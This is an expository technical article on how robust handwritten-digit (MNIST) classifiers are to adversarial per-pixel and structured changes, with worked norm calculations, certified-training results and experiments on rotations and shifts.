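# Robustness of handwritten digit classifiers to structured and spatially correlated changes

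## Digit classifiers, attacks and the usual per-pixel measure of robustness

A handwritten digit classifier is a program that guesses which of the ten digits a picture shows. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, and good ones classify more than 99% of unaltered pictures correctly. Someone who deliberately alters the pictures can make these classifiers err far more often, sometimes with changes that would not confuse a human reader. Robustness is a classifier's ability to give the right answer despite such changes.

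Researchers usually measure robustness per pixel, by limiting the size of the pixel changes without restricting how those changes relate to one another. In real handwriting, neighbouring pixels usually change together, as when a stroke leans or a blot covers a corner. A network that resists scattered changes may still fail against these. But most of the attacks, proofs and well-known results in the field use the per-pixel measure, so work on other kinds of change has to start from it.

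### Images, scores and margins

MNIST, the main test bed, is a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Researchers train on 60,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. *Veriphi* (2026), a paper on network verification, uses the same split. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, represented by 784 numbers that run here from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). Most pixels are at or very near 0 or 1.

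A classifier is a function that turns the 784 numbers into ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) sets out its theory for the simplest case, a network that multiplies the image by a matrix of weights, replaces every negative result with zero (a step called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. Convolutional networks, the usual choice in experiments, slide small filters over the image in their early layers. They therefore use information about which pixels are neighbours, which the usual measure of robustness leaves out.

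The margin is the true digit's score minus the highest of the other nine scores. If an image of a 4 scores 7.1 for "4", 5.6 for "9" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.5. A positive margin means a correct answer. (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, defines the margin with the predicted digit in place of the true one, which comes to the same thing whenever the network is right.)

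An adversarial example is an altered image that has a negative margin but that a human would still read correctly. To make this testable, researchers fix a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of an image that an attacker may produce. The classifier is robust on that image if the margin stays positive for every member of the set, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only if the set is specified.

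### Four ways to size a change

Perturbation sets usually limit the size of a change by a norm. For example, a change that adds 0.3 to one pixel, subtracts 0.4 from another and leaves the other 782 alone has an L∞ norm of 0.4, an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L1 norm of 0.7.

- The L0 norm counts the changed pixels: 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 norm takes the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
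- The L-infinity norm takes the largest single change: 0.4.

All images within a given distance of the original form a ball, here called a per-pixel ball, and the norm used to measure distance determines which changes an attacker can make. An L0 ball lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels, each by at most 0.3. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L1 norm of about 235 and an L2 norm of 8.4. Turning a single background pixel to full ink has size 1 in all four norms and falls outside the L-infinity ball, although the digit stays legible. Moving the same changes to different pixels leaves all four norms unchanged, so these balls can fail to capture structured change.

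### Attacks and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on MNIST around it. The attack begins at a random point in the ball. It computes how the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the true digit, responds to each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result lies outside the ball, the attack returns to the nearest point inside, and then it repeats. In symbols, one round is

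x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) ),

where α is the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π the return to the ball. On MNIST Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step. Even that was enough to bring their ordinarily trained network from 99.2% accuracy down to 6.4%.

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images. For each batch of training images, the program attacks the images using the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. It must compute new attacks for each batch because the network has changed. The goal is to find the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss over the perturbation set, and PGD is used to approximate the worst case.

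The results of adversarial training depend heavily on the attack used and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack at this radius, the network learned to handle that attack's narrow range of outputs but had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD returned the same digit for every image, though the same networks could learn to classify clean digits well. Training against PGD worked for a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a further layer of 1,024 units.

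### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. It can only overstate robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under the one-step attack. PGD lowered the same network's accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random restarts per image. A later attack, which Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) cite in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, lowered it to 88.79%.

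Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The later drop was small, which fits the conjecture. But this is evidence about search methods, and there could still be isolated weak spots that gradient-based attacks don't find.

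Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's answer has been proved correct over the whole perturbation set. Computing the exact worst-case margin usually takes too much computation, so verification programs calculate a pessimistic estimate of it. A positive estimate proves that the image is safe, but a negative one may mean either that the image is vulnerable or that the estimate is too crude. As Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues explain, a sound verifier never passes a vulnerable image but may fail to pass a robust one, so true robustness lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

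The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on the verifier as much as on the network. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, ran three verifiers on one small MNIST network at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The loosest certified 12.31% of the images, the middle one 52.31% and the tightest 86.15%, while accuracy under PGD attack was 90.00%. The tightest took about five and a half hours per image, compared with about 19 seconds for the middle one.

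### Interval bounds and randomised smoothing

Interval bounds need the least computation of the common proof methods. They replace each pixel's value with a range, so that under a limit of 0.3 a pixel at 0.5 becomes the range from 0.2 to 0.8, and carry the ranges through the network layer by layer. The verifier then compares the lowest possible score of the true digit with the highest possible score of each other digit. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) uses the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as a toy example, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, ReLU cuts that to between 0 and 2, and so y lies between 0 and 2 and is never negative. Interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on one another. If two units in a network both equal x, their difference is always 0, yet for x between −1 and 1 the intervals give a difference anywhere from −2 to 2.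 This slack grows exponentially with depth, and on an ordinary network the bounds prove very little. They work on networks trained with the interval-based worst case in the loss. *CTBENCH* reports that training with interval bounds still produces better certified networks than training with tighter bounds.

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier without altering the network inside it. The program makes many copies of the image, alters each at random, usually by adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and takes the majority vote of the network's answers. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the winning digit takes a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse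 of the standard normal distribution function. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) runs the method on MNIST as a comparison with σ = 0.25, for which a 99% majority gives a radius of about 0.58. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is a change of about 0.02 each, so the L2 guarantee covers little of an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3. Because the program estimates p from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen high confidence, not with certainty.

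### How 0.3 became the standard, and where it stands

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their MNIST network at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, published the code, and invited others to break it. Later papers that attacked the network kept the same radius. No classifier can be robust at a radius of 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel by that much can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, but training did not succeed above 0.3.

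The size of the allowed change can affect which model looks more robust. Because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, rounding each one to 0 or 1 removes almost every change of up to 0.3. Schott and colleagues argued that the Mądry network did little better than such rounding, and that its training had overfitted the L-infinity norm. In their comparison, a cut-off of 0.3 favoured the Mądry network, while one of 0.35 would have favoured their own rounding-based model. Robustness can also drop sharply just past the training radius. Maleki and colleagues trained a small convolutional network at 0.1 and certified 94.33% of their test images at that radius. At 0.15 they certified only 8.00%, and PGD left only 32.00% correctly classified, so most of the drop reflected real vulnerability rather than a failure of the proof.

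At 0.3, work from 2025 and 2026 has brought the two bounds close together. In a benchmark presented at ICML 2025, Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods on one seven-layer convolutional network, taking equal care over each method's settings. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) used the same architecture for AD-CERT, which trains a network partly on interval bounds and partly to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". Maleki and colleagues used a much smaller network, with about 166,000 weights, and 300 test images.

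| Network and training | Clean | Certified at 0.3 | Under attack at 0.3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer, adversarial training with PGD | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% | Mao and colleagues |
| Seven-layer, EDAC (a refined adversarial training) | 99.51% | about 0% | 95.02% | Mao and colleagues |
| Seven-layer, interval bounds | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% | Mao and colleagues |
| Seven-layer, TAPS (interval bounds for the early layers, PGD for the rest) | 98.56% | 93.95% | 94.66% | Mao and colleagues |
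| Seven-layer, AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | Melis and colleagues |
| Small, interval bounds | 99.00% | 71.67% | 78.33% | Maleki and colleagues |
| Small, CROWN-IBP (interval plus linear bounds) | 97.67% | 83.33% | 85.67% | Maleki and colleagues |

For the AD-CERT network, true robustness at this radius lies between 93.98% and 94.64%, a range of only 0.66 percentage points. Its lead over TAPS is less certain, because it amounts to three images in 10,000 and the two papers used different verifiers. The six certified training methods that Mao and colleagues compared all fell within about a third of a percentage point of each other. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned such methods over the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They likewise found that the advances of recent years were much smaller than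 originally claimed, especially at larger radii.

A zero in the table means that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network may well be as robust as its attacked accuracy suggests, but nobody has proved it. The lower rows show why no single figure should be quoted for the robustness of MNIST classifiers. Interval training gave 93.80% on the large network and 71.67% on the small one, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error, which is two or three percentage points on 300 images. Network size probably explains much of the gap, along with training, since Maleki and colleagues wanted networks on which to compare verifiers and trained theirs for only 20 epochs (passes through the data).

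### Three families of structured change

All these figures are for one perturbation set. The structured changes that matter for digits fall into three families, each with its own measure of size.

One family of changes moves ink, meaning brightness, from one pixel to another. Examples are rotating a digit, sliding it sideways and bending a stroke. Researchers limit the angle, the distance, or the displacements in a deformation field, which specifies where in the original image each pixel takes its value from. They can also limit the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one image into the other by moving ink, where work is the amount of ink moved times the distance. Moving half a pixel's worth of ink two pixels to the left takes 1 unit of work.

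In another family of attacks, the attacker picks a contiguous block of pixels, called a patch, or a few whole rows or columns, and overwrites them with any values. A 5 by 5 pixel patch covers about 3% of an MNIST image. A softer version limits the change by a group norm, which adds up the size of the change within each block, so that a change concentrated in a few blocks counts as small.

The remaining family adds a pattern across the whole image, such as a soft shadow or faint regular stripes. Some of these patterns are smooth, with neighbouring pixels changing by nearly equal amounts. Others are low-rank, meaning that the change, written as a 28-by-28 matrix, is the sum of a few products, each of one column of numbers and one row. One such product takes 56 numbers to describe, compared with 784 for an arbitrary change. The usual measure for low-rank patterns is the nuclear norm, which is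 the sum of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of the column-times-row products that make it up.

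## Why a per-pixel limit can miss a structured change

Per-pixel norms don't depend on where the changed pixels are, so a slight shift of a stroke can count as a very large change, while a grey haze over the whole image can fall within the limit. This mismatch is easy to calculate for a single bar of ink, and then for classifiers simple enough to solve by hand.

### A bar that moves one pixel

A vertical bar 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, at full ink on an empty background, looks much like a handwritten 1. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, its left column goes blank, a new column fills on the right, and the column between them keeps its ink, so 40 pixels change by 1 each.

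For comparison, a haze spread over the image without moving the bar raises every background pixel from 0 to 0.3 and lowers every ink pixel from 1 to 0.7.

| Measure | Bar moves one pixel | Haze of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 40 | 784 |
| L1 | 40 | 235 |
| L2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.3 |
| Wasserstein cost per unit of ink | 1 pixel | undefined |

The haze is a larger change than the shift in the L0, L1 and L2 norms, but it lies inside the standard L-infinity ball of radius 0.3, while the shift lies far outside. The shift is small in Wasserstein distance because it moves 40 units of ink by only one pixel. This distance is undefined for the haze because it requires both images to have the same total ink, and the haze raises the total from 40 units to 251.

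A larger ball does not solve the problem. An L-infinity ball needs a radius of 1 to contain the shift, but a ball that large contains every possible image. An L2 ball needs a radius of 6.3. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, discuss an example from a talk by Ian Goodfellow in which an L2 ball of radius only 3.96 contains both a natural 3 and a natural 7. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout such a ball must misclassify at least one of the two digits.

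### The worst change to a linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight, sums the results and adds a bias b to get a score s = w·x + b. Suppose it chooses between two digits and a positive s means the right one, so s acts as the margin. A change δ to the image alters the score by w·δ, regardless of the image. The worst change in a perturbation set is the one that lowers the score most.

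When a norm limits the change, the worst drop equals the radius times the dual norm of w. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) defines the dual norm as the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has norm at most 1. Each perturbation set has its own dual norm.

An L-infinity limit of radius ε lets each pixel change separately by up to ε. The score drops most when every pixel moves by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight, for a total drop of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights.

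Suppose an image is divided into non-overlapping blocks, and an attacker can change any k of them, each by an L2 size of at most r. The most harmful change within a block points opposite to the block's weights and lowers the score by r times their L2 norm. Drops in different blocks add, so the attacker picks the k blocks with the largest weight norms, and the worst total drop is r times the sum of those norms. Under a group-norm limit of r, the attacker does best to put the whole change in the block with the largest weight norm.

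Suppose the change has **nuclear norm** at most r. Write the weights as a 28-by-28 matrix W and the change as a sum of products σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ, where uⱼ and vⱼ have length 1 and the σⱼ are nonnegative and add up to at most r. Each product changes the score by σⱼ(uⱼᵀWvⱼ), which in absolute value is at most σⱼ times the largest singular value of W. The score can therefore drop by at most r times that singular value. The attacker can cause this drop with the single product −ruvᵀ, where u and v are the top pair of singular vectors of W.

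Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, use these top singular vectors to attack neural networks, and also apply the idea block by block. They write that the chosen block is the one whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but by the derivation above it should be the one whose gradient has the largest singular value. For example, a block whose gradient has singular values 1 and 1 has a nuclear norm of 2 but allows a drop of only 1 per unit of radius, while one with singular values 1.5 and 0 has a nuclear norm of 1.5 and allows a drop of 1.5.

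Moving one unit of ink from pixel i to pixel j changes the score by wⱼ − wᵢ. If the limit is on the amount of ink moved times the distance it travels, the attacker looks for the largest drop in weight per pixel of distance, starting from a pixel that has ink.

These formulas make it easy to build a classifier that is provably safe in the ball but fails on the shift. One such classifier has a weight of 0.1 on the 20 pixels of the bar's left column, −0.1 on the 20 pixels just to the right of the bar, and zero elsewhere. The bar scores 2. The absolute weights sum to 4, so a change of up to 0.3 per pixel can lower the score by at most 1.2, which leaves a margin of at least 0.8. Moving the bar one pixel right takes it off the positive weights and onto the negative ones. Each of these changes lowers the score by 2, so the score falls to −2 and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

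It is just as easy to build a classifier with the opposite failure. Suppose the score is 4 minus 0.05 times the total ink, so that the bar again scores 2. An attacker can move the ink anywhere without changing the score, but adding 0.3 to every background pixel adds 223 units of ink and lowers the score by 11.2.

### Which weight patterns each set exposes

The differences between the sets are easy to see on a 4-by-4 pixel grid. In all six patterns below, the absolute weights sum to 16, so an L-infinity attacker can do equal damage to each. The blocks are the four 2-by-2 quarters of the grid. The rows of the "balanced" pattern are ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+, which are all perpendicular to each other. The last column assumes that the pixel where the move starts has ink.

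| Weights | L-infinity, radius 1 | One block, L2 size 1 | Two blocks, L2 size 1 each | Nuclear norm, radius 1 | One unit of ink moved one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 everywhere | 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Chequerboard of +1 and −1 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Balanced +1 and −1 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 throughout one block | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 along the top row | 16 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 8 | 4 |
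| 4 down the diagonal | 16 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 4 | 4 |

Values can be compared only within a column, since a radius of 1 allows a different amount of change in each set. An attack on one block does four times as much damage to weights concentrated in that block as to weights spread evenly. If the attacker can change two blocks, the top row becomes more exposed than the concentrated block, because the row's weights fall in two quarters. A nuclear-norm attacker does twice as much damage to the row as to the diagonal, although both consist of four weights of 4, because a single column-times-row product can match a straight row but it takes four to match a diagonal.

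The chequerboard is as exposed to low-rank changes as the uniform pattern, because it is also the product of a single column and a single row. It looks like the roughest possible pattern, so a low-rank pattern need not be smooth. The two patterns differ in their response to ink movement, which leaves a uniform score unchanged but affects a chequerboard score because the chequerboard's values change by 2 at every step.

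The perturbation set used in training can influence which pattern of weights a classifier learns. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) recounts that, under mild conditions, training a linear classifier for the worst case in a norm ball is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. For L-infinity changes, the penalty is on the L1 norm, which would be 16 for every pattern in the table, so it would not favor the uniform weights over the concentrated block. Whether robustness to one set must sometimes reduce robustness to another is a separate question, and there are proofs about it for particular kinds of data.

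### Random noise and correlation

Correlation also matters when nobody chooses the change. Suppose random noise n with mean zero falls on the image, and let S be its covariance matrix. The diagonal of S holds the variance of the noise at each pixel, and the other entries record how far pairs of pixels move together. The score changes by w·n, the sum of wᵢnᵢ over all pixels. The variance of that sum is the sum of wᵢwⱼSᵢⱼ over all pairs, or in matrix form

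variance of the score change = wᵀSw.

Suppose a classifier's score gives 16 pixels a weight of 1 each, and the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise is independent, the variances add to 0.16 and the score has a standard deviation of 0.4. If all 16 pixels move together, the score moves by 16 times the common amount, so its standard deviation is 1.6, four times as large. For Gaussian noise and a margin of 0.8, the chance of a wrong answer rises from 2.3% to 31%, even though the noise at each pixel is no stronger.

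If the weights instead alternate between +1 and −1, independent noise still gives the score a standard deviation of 0.4, but fully correlated noise cancels and leaves the score unchanged. So correlation can increase or decrease the noise's effect on the score, depending on whether pixels that change together have weights of the same sign.

Even weak correlation can matter in a large image. If the noise in every pair of pixels has correlation ρ, the weighted sum of the noise has variance σ²[(1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ(Σwᵢ)²], where σ² is the noise variance at each pixel and wᵢ are the weights. With 784 equal weights and ρ = 0.1, the sum's standard deviation is 8.9 times what it would be with independent noise.

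*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares random noise with the worst-case change. It considers how large the noise must be to change a linear classifier's answer with some small probability, relative to the smallest L2 change that alters the answer. This ratio is of the order ‖w‖₂ / ‖√S w‖₂, where w is the classifier's weight vector and S is the noise's covariance matrix, scaled to a total variance of 1. For independent noise on a 784-pixel image, the ratio is √784 = 28. It is also about 28 for correlated noise if the weights are unrelated to the noise pattern. If nearly all the variance lies in one direction and the weights line up with it, the ratio can fall to around 1, and random noise becomes about as dangerous as a deliberate attack.

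The Gaussian formula for unstructured noise is about right for real digits. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest change that altered its answer had an average L2 size of 0.08. Noise in a random direction needed a size of 0.97, 12 times as much, to alter the answer 1% of the time. The formula also gives 12, since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean and 28/2.33 = 12. The measured ratio was about 11 for a classifier that uses products of two pixels and about 10 for one that uses products of three.

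In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks with four kinds of noise, all scaled to the same L2 size before clipping to the valid pixel range. The first was independent at every pixel, and the next two added a single random value to each whole column or each whole row. The fourth altered only the image's singular values, which changes the strengths of its existing column-times-row patterns without adding new ones. The fourth kind generally did the least harm on MNIST, while independent noise and the row and column offsets often reduced confidence and changed answers at lower noise levels.

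Soleymani and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's values using the other images in the batch. They argue that it amplifies patterns absent from the original image, and similar networks without it did lose accuracy more gradually. But the number of patterns in the noisy image cannot be the whole explanation, because row and column offsets did damage even though they often left measures of rank unchanged or lowered them. The direction of the noise also matters, as expected from wᵀSw. Keeping the same answer is not always a success. Soleymani and colleagues give an example in which the noise made a 5 look more like an 8 to a person, but the network still classified it as a 5 with high confidence.

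### Structured sets outside and inside the ball

Structured changes can fall outside a per-pixel guarantee or be a milder special case of the changes it covers, depending on the set of structured changes considered.

The guarantee does not cover images in a structured set that lie outside the ball. Shifting the bar by one pixel produces such an image at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. A network could therefore have a certified accuracy of 94% at this radius and still misclassify every shifted digit.

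If the whole structured set lies inside the ball, the guarantee covers all of it. A horizontal shift by a fraction t of a pixel, computed by linear interpolation, replaces each pixel's value with 1 − t times that value plus t times its left neighbour's, so no pixel changes by more than t. Every horizontal shift of up to 0.3 pixels therefore lies inside the standard ball, for any digit. So does a soft shadow that changes no pixel by more than 0.3.

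For sets like these, the ball usually overstates the danger because it also contains changes that the structured attacker cannot make. Suppose that all pixels must brighten or darken by the same amount, up to 0.3, and ignore the limits at 0 and 1. The worst drop is 0.3 times the absolute value of the sum of the weights. For the full ball, it is 0.3 times the sum of their absolute values. The two are equal if all weights have the same sign. With 784 weights of size 1 and random signs, the absolute value of the sum is typically about 22, while the sum of the absolute values is 784, so the ball overstates the danger by a factor of about 35.

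Whether a structured change falls within the limit can depend on the norm. A 5 by 5 patch falls outside the L-infinity ball if it changes any pixel by more than 0.3, but it always fits in an L0 ball that allows 25 pixels to change. Using that L0 ball overstates the danger, because the patch can sit in only 576 positions, while there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 pixels out of 784.

Other sets of changes are only partly within the per-pixel limit. A rotation of 1.7 degrees moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by about 0.3 pixels. At much larger angles, pixels on a sharp stroke edge at that distance can change by more than the limit allows, even if most of the image barely changes.

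For a structured set inside the ball, certified accuracy over the ball is still a lower bound on accuracy against that set. Accuracy under a PGD attack on the ball is no longer an upper bound, because PGD may succeed with scattered changes that are not in the set. If the set extends outside the ball, neither figure bounds the accuracy. A structured attack that succeeds with a change inside the ball is also a successful per-pixel attack, and it refutes any certificate for that image.

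### Converting one radius into another

In a space with finitely many dimensions, all norms are equivalent: each is at most a constant times any other. A guarantee in one norm therefore always implies some guarantee in another. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that the implied guarantee may be shallow. The constants show why. For an image of d pixels,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞,

and √784 is 28. A guarantee at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 implies one at an L2 radius of only 0.3, because an attacker with an L2 budget could spend it all on one pixel. Converting back divides by 28 and leaves an L-infinity radius of 0.011. Each step is the best that holds for changes of every shape, yet the round trip has lost 96% of the radius. To cover the standard L-infinity ball with an L2 guarantee would take an L2 radius of 8.4, more than twice the radius at which a ball can contain both a 3 and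 a 7.

Converting to a nuclear-norm radius works no better. The nuclear norm of a 28-by-28 change is between 1 and √28 (about 5.3) times its L2 norm. An L-infinity guarantee of 0.3 converts to a nuclear-norm radius of 0.3. But a change that brightens every pixel by 0.3 has a nuclear norm of 8.4 and is still covered by the original guarantee. The converted guarantee extends only 1/28 as far in that direction, because its radius must be small enough to exclude single-pixel changes larger than 0.3.

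A change with a small Wasserstein distance can still alter individual pixels by a large amount. In a digit with 100 units of ink, moving one unit by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 pixels per unit of ink but an L-infinity distance of 1. A proof of robustness over the standard L-infinity ball therefore guarantees almost nothing against an attacker limited only by Wasserstein distance.

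Another way to compare norms is to match the volumes of their balls. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the L-infinity ball of radius η fills a vanishing share of the L2 ball of radius η√d that encloses it. For MNIST at η = 0.3, the share is less than one part in 10²⁴⁰. An L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity ball has a radius of about 0.48η√d, or 4.1 in this case. Matching volumes makes experiments with the two norms fairer, but a guarantee for one ball does not carry over to the other, because neither contains the other. The shifted bar, with its L2 size of 6.3, lies outside both.

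### How far the linear argument carries over to networks

Near a given image, a neural network's margin is approximately linear, with the margin's gradient g in place of w. The formulas for linear scores then estimate the worst small change in each set, and gᵀSg estimates the margin's variance under weak noise.

*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) turns the variance formula into a training penalty. The penalty uses the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer and comes from a second-order expansion that holds for small noise and a nearly ideal classifier. Roth and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using noise with the same correlations as the photographs. The network trained with a penalty that accounted for correlation kept 65.8% accuracy, compared with 48.7%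 for one whose penalty treated pixels as independent. On MNIST under PGD, the two penalties gave similar accuracy, at 89.5% and 90.0%. This fits the paper's finding on CIFAR-10 that correlations in PGD's changes fade within a short distance, which leaves little long-range structure to exploit.

According to Franceschi and colleagues, their results on per-pixel noise extend to networks if the decision boundary near the image, where the classifier switches from one answer to another, fits between two parallel flat surfaces. The closer together those surfaces are, the more accurate the linear formula is. The paper cites evidence that the boundaries of large image networks are nearly flat along random directions. That evidence may not apply to an attacker, who does not choose directions at random, or to a structured change, which can move the image far from its starting point.

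A small example from Fawzi and colleagues shows how the estimate can go wrong. The task is to tell a vertical line from a horizontal one on a grid of 2 by 2 pixels. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can classify every image correctly by summing the pixel values, but changing every pixel by a is enough to fool it. With a = 0.05, the L2 size of that change is 0.1.

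A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction of the line instead. Its score is (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), which equals 1 for a vertical line in pixels 1 and 2. The gradient there is (1, 1, −1, −1), with an L2 norm of 2, so the linear formula predicts that an L2 change of 0.5 will bring the score to zero. The smallest change that does so has size 0.71 and moves half a unit of ink from pixel 2 to pixel 3. For L-infinity changes, the formula predicts a radius of 0.25, but the true radius is 0.5. If x₁ = x₄ and x₂ = x₃, the gradient is zero and the formula predicts no sensitivity.

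Networks can also be more fragile than tests on random nearby inputs suggest. Soleymani and colleagues constructed deep networks with batch normalisation in which certain pairs of nearly identical inputs move apart exponentially with depth. Randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs showed almost no such growth, so adding random noise to an image would miss the direction in which the network is fragile.

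On MNIST, the limits on pixel values may also put part of the damage predicted by ε‖w‖₁ out of reach, because a background pixel at 0 can only rise and an ink pixel at 1 can only fall. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) examined 500 MNIST test images and found that most adversarial examples lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the limits of the valid pixel range. For an ordinarily trained network, searches within sets of six adversarial directions per image found the boundary outside the valid range 90% of the time. With adversarial training, the boundary in such directions was also more curved on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

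Shifts add another difficulty because their direction in pixel space keeps changing. As the bar moves right by one pixel, ink leaves its left column and enters the column just to its right. Over the next pixel of movement, two different columns change, so the new direction is perpendicular to the first. The gradient at the original image describes how the score responds only to the first step, and only while that step is small. An attack or proof covering larger movements has to follow the image along its path.

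## Experiments with rotations, shifts and bent strokes

A program rotates a digit, shifts it or bends one of its strokes by changing where in the original image it samples each pixel's value. The resulting image often lies far outside the standard per-pixel ball, as the shifted bar did.

### Searching over three numbers

A rotation followed by a shift takes only three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift a and a vertical shift b. A point at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

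u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b.

Each pixel in the transformed image takes its value from a position in the original image that usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then blends the four nearest pixels, giving closer ones more weight. If the position lies 0.3 pixels to the right of the top-left neighbour and 0.2 pixels below it, the four weights are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. Positions outside the image usually count as background.

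*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an early method, searched outwards from the original image for the smallest of these transformations that changes a classifier's answer. It measured a transformation's size by the length of the path through the intermediate images, because the L2 distance between two images stops growing once their strokes no longer overlap. The search moved in steps of half a pixel and 9 degrees. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

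In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) used gradients to avoid that computation. Their algorithm, ManiFool, computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels and keeps only the part that a small rotation or shift can produce. It transforms the image slightly in that direction and repeats these steps until the classifier's answer changes.

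Gradient search can miss most of the damaging transformations. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways to search rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction: a 200-step gradient search, the worst of ten random transformations, and an exhaustive grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The grid has 775 points, so testing all 10,000 MNIST test images takes 7.75 million runs of the network, which is practical. An exhaustive search over pixel values is not, because even two values for each of the 784 pixels would give a grid of about 10²³⁶ points.

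An ordinarily trained MNIST network correctly classified 79.84% of images under the gradient search, 73.32% under the ten random tries and 26.02% under the grid. A network adversarially trained against L-infinity changes scored 81.23%, 51.18% and 1.20%. L-infinity training had therefore removed nearly all resistance to rotations and shifts, though the gradient search alone would have shown a slight improvement.

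Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to find out why grid search finds more adversarial examples than gradient search. On MNIST they saw large flat regions, where the gradient gives little indication of which direction to search. On photographs they saw many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. Mądry and colleagues saw no such problem in their restart tests of PGD on pixels. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used the same default grid size as Engstrom and colleagues and confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial examples.

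Even the grid gives only an upper bound on true robustness, since a damaging transformation may lie between its points.

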